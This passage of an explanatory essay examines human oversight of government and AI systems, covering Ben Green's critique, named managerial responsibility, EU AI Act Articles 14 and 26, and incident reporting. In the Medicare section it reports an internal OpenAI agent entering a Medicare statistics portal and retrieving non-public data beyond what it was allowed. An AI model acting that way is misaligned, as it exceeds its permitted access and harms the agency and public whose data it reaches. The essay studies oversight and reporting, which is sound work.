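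In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. People mostly can't do what the policies expect, such as spotting a wrong recommendation and overruling it. The policies also give the impression that somebody is in control, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and for the vendors and officials responsible to escape scrutiny.

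Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that people can oversee it in the proposed way. The public could then review the case before the agency went ahead. The department running Robodebt would have struggled at the first step, since it had not estimated how many debts the system would overstate.

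The research on approval prompts supports Green's demand for evidence better than a general claim that people can't oversee machines. Reviewers caught far more in Yan's experiment than in Anthropic's, so a rule that only requires a human reviewer guarantees very little, though a particular arrangement may work well. Green's proposal would delay some useful systems by months. It also depends on a public process that a private insurer doesn't have.

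### The case for naming someone anyway

Neither Elish nor Green shows that organisations should stop naming people as responsible. A customer whose claim the system refused needs somebody who can explain and reverse the refusal, and a clerk with a warning needs somebody to send it to. Bara also argues that if a process is accountable instead of a person, nobody has enough reason to keep doing the checks once they become tedious.

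The objection is much stronger against holding the nearest person responsible than against holding responsible whoever set the conditions. The clerk can fairly answer for whether she read what she had time to read, but whoever set the target of 400 claims should answer for giving her only 72 seconds to read each one.

Since 2016, British banks have had to record what each senior manager is responsible for, and regulators can act against a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 they fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the supplier. The case shows that a regulator can penalise the person who had control without excusing the organisation,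 though one case can't show whether the threat of a fine makes managers more careful.

The executive named as responsible for a system may not control every part of it. If the supplier can replace the model overnight, she answers for behaviour she had no chance to test. The contract with the supplier should therefore give her notice of changes and the right to keep the old version for a while, and she should be able to refuse the role if it doesn't.

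### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14, which covers human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers must build them in where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to take, or both. Overseers must be able to do five things, as appropriate and proportionate, and human factors research suggests a difficulty with each.

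| What Article 14 says overseers must be able to do | The difficulty |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect malfunctions | People miss rare faults in a system that usually works |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | General warnings barely change behaviour |
| Interpret its output correctly | Explanations can raise confidence without improving judgement |
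| Disregard, override or reverse its output | They need time and evidence of their own |
| Intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | A safe state for one unit may be unsafe for a whole fleet |

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

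Under Article 26, deployers must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

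These articles partly answer Elish's objection, because an overseer with authority and training has more than nominal control. But neither article limits how many systems one person may oversee or sets a minimum time for a decision. "Necessary support" could arguably include time, and a court or regulator may eventually say so. Green's objection still applies, because a provider can satisfy much of Article 14 by making oversight possible without showing how often overseers catch an error.

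The duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. The list includes decisions by public authorities to reclaim welfare benefits, but not claims for spoiled food. A European Robodebt might still fall outside these articles, because software that only averages a person's income by a fixed rule may not count as AI under the Act.

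### The Medicare portal and incident reporting

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The government heard nothing until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages the government later tabled in parliament.

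| Interval | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days | Monitoring of agents as they work |
| From that record to an email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September | 29 days | A rule on whom to notify, and when |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | An agreed contact and a list of people to alert |

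Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had used an unacceptable route, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The complaint is fair, but a notification deadline would have affected only the time between OpenAI finding the breach and reporting it. The longest delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach, which it found in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs.

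The second interval shows most clearly why an organisation has to arrange reporting beforehand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first and was still trying to "come up with a standard to apply", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. OpenAI was therefore still working out its reporting rule during the incident. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister in early September and didn't mention the breach. According to Kwon, Altman didn't know about it, though others in the company did.

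OpenAI eventually emailed Services Australia at 2:42 in the morning, using an address the agency keeps for security tips from the public, and described a "security vulnerability". The agency's security team found the email almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep of the inbox, and confirmed the problem on 15 September. The agency might have reacted faster if OpenAI had telephoned, or had written in the subject line that an AI agent had already been inside the agency's server. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email.

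Kwon said that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the company now notifies affected parties immediately and sends them regular updates. An early report lets the recipient start looking for damage at once, and the sender can correct any errors later, though a recipient who gets too many false alarms may stop reading them. The EU AI Act's rules on serious incidents give providers of high-risk systems at most 15 days to report in most cases, and let them send an incomplete report first. OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents by October, too many to work out a new procedure each time.

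The government began its review in September. The *Terms of Reference* from the prime minister's department (PM&C) cover thresholds and pathways for reporting, AI firms' obligations, and roles and escalation within government, so the review dealt with the third interval as well as the second. In November ministers accepted all 18 recommendations and announced an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government has not published the full report, so outsiders can't judge how well its agencies handled those nine days. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the legislation is due in parliament in 2027. Until it passes, AI companies decide for themselves whether to report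 such a breach.

A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee prompt reports. Australian agencies must already report serious breaches of personal data to the privacy regulator, and the law gives them 30 days to assess a suspected one. Yet auditors found that Services Australia, the agency that heard late from OpenAI, had reported 117 of 165 breaches (71%) at least 50 days after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

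Fear of punishment is another reason to stay silent. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises a parliamentary committee's proposal to combine clear deadlines with a promise that regulators won't use certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, though they could still investigate independently. Similarly, in American aviation, pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA database within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. Some careless people escape punishment this way, but investigators hear about near misses, which no victim will report. British MPs listed the lack of mandatory reporting of AI incidents and near misses among ten weaknesses in the UK's safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

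The claims office can settle most of this on one page before launch. The page would define an incident, including a wrong payment that a clerk caught in time, and list who must hear about it within an hour and within a day. It would also give a phone number at the supplier that someone answers at night, and the supplier's contract would require it to call the office in the same way. The office should then send a test report on a Saturday and see how long it takes to reach someone who can stop the system.
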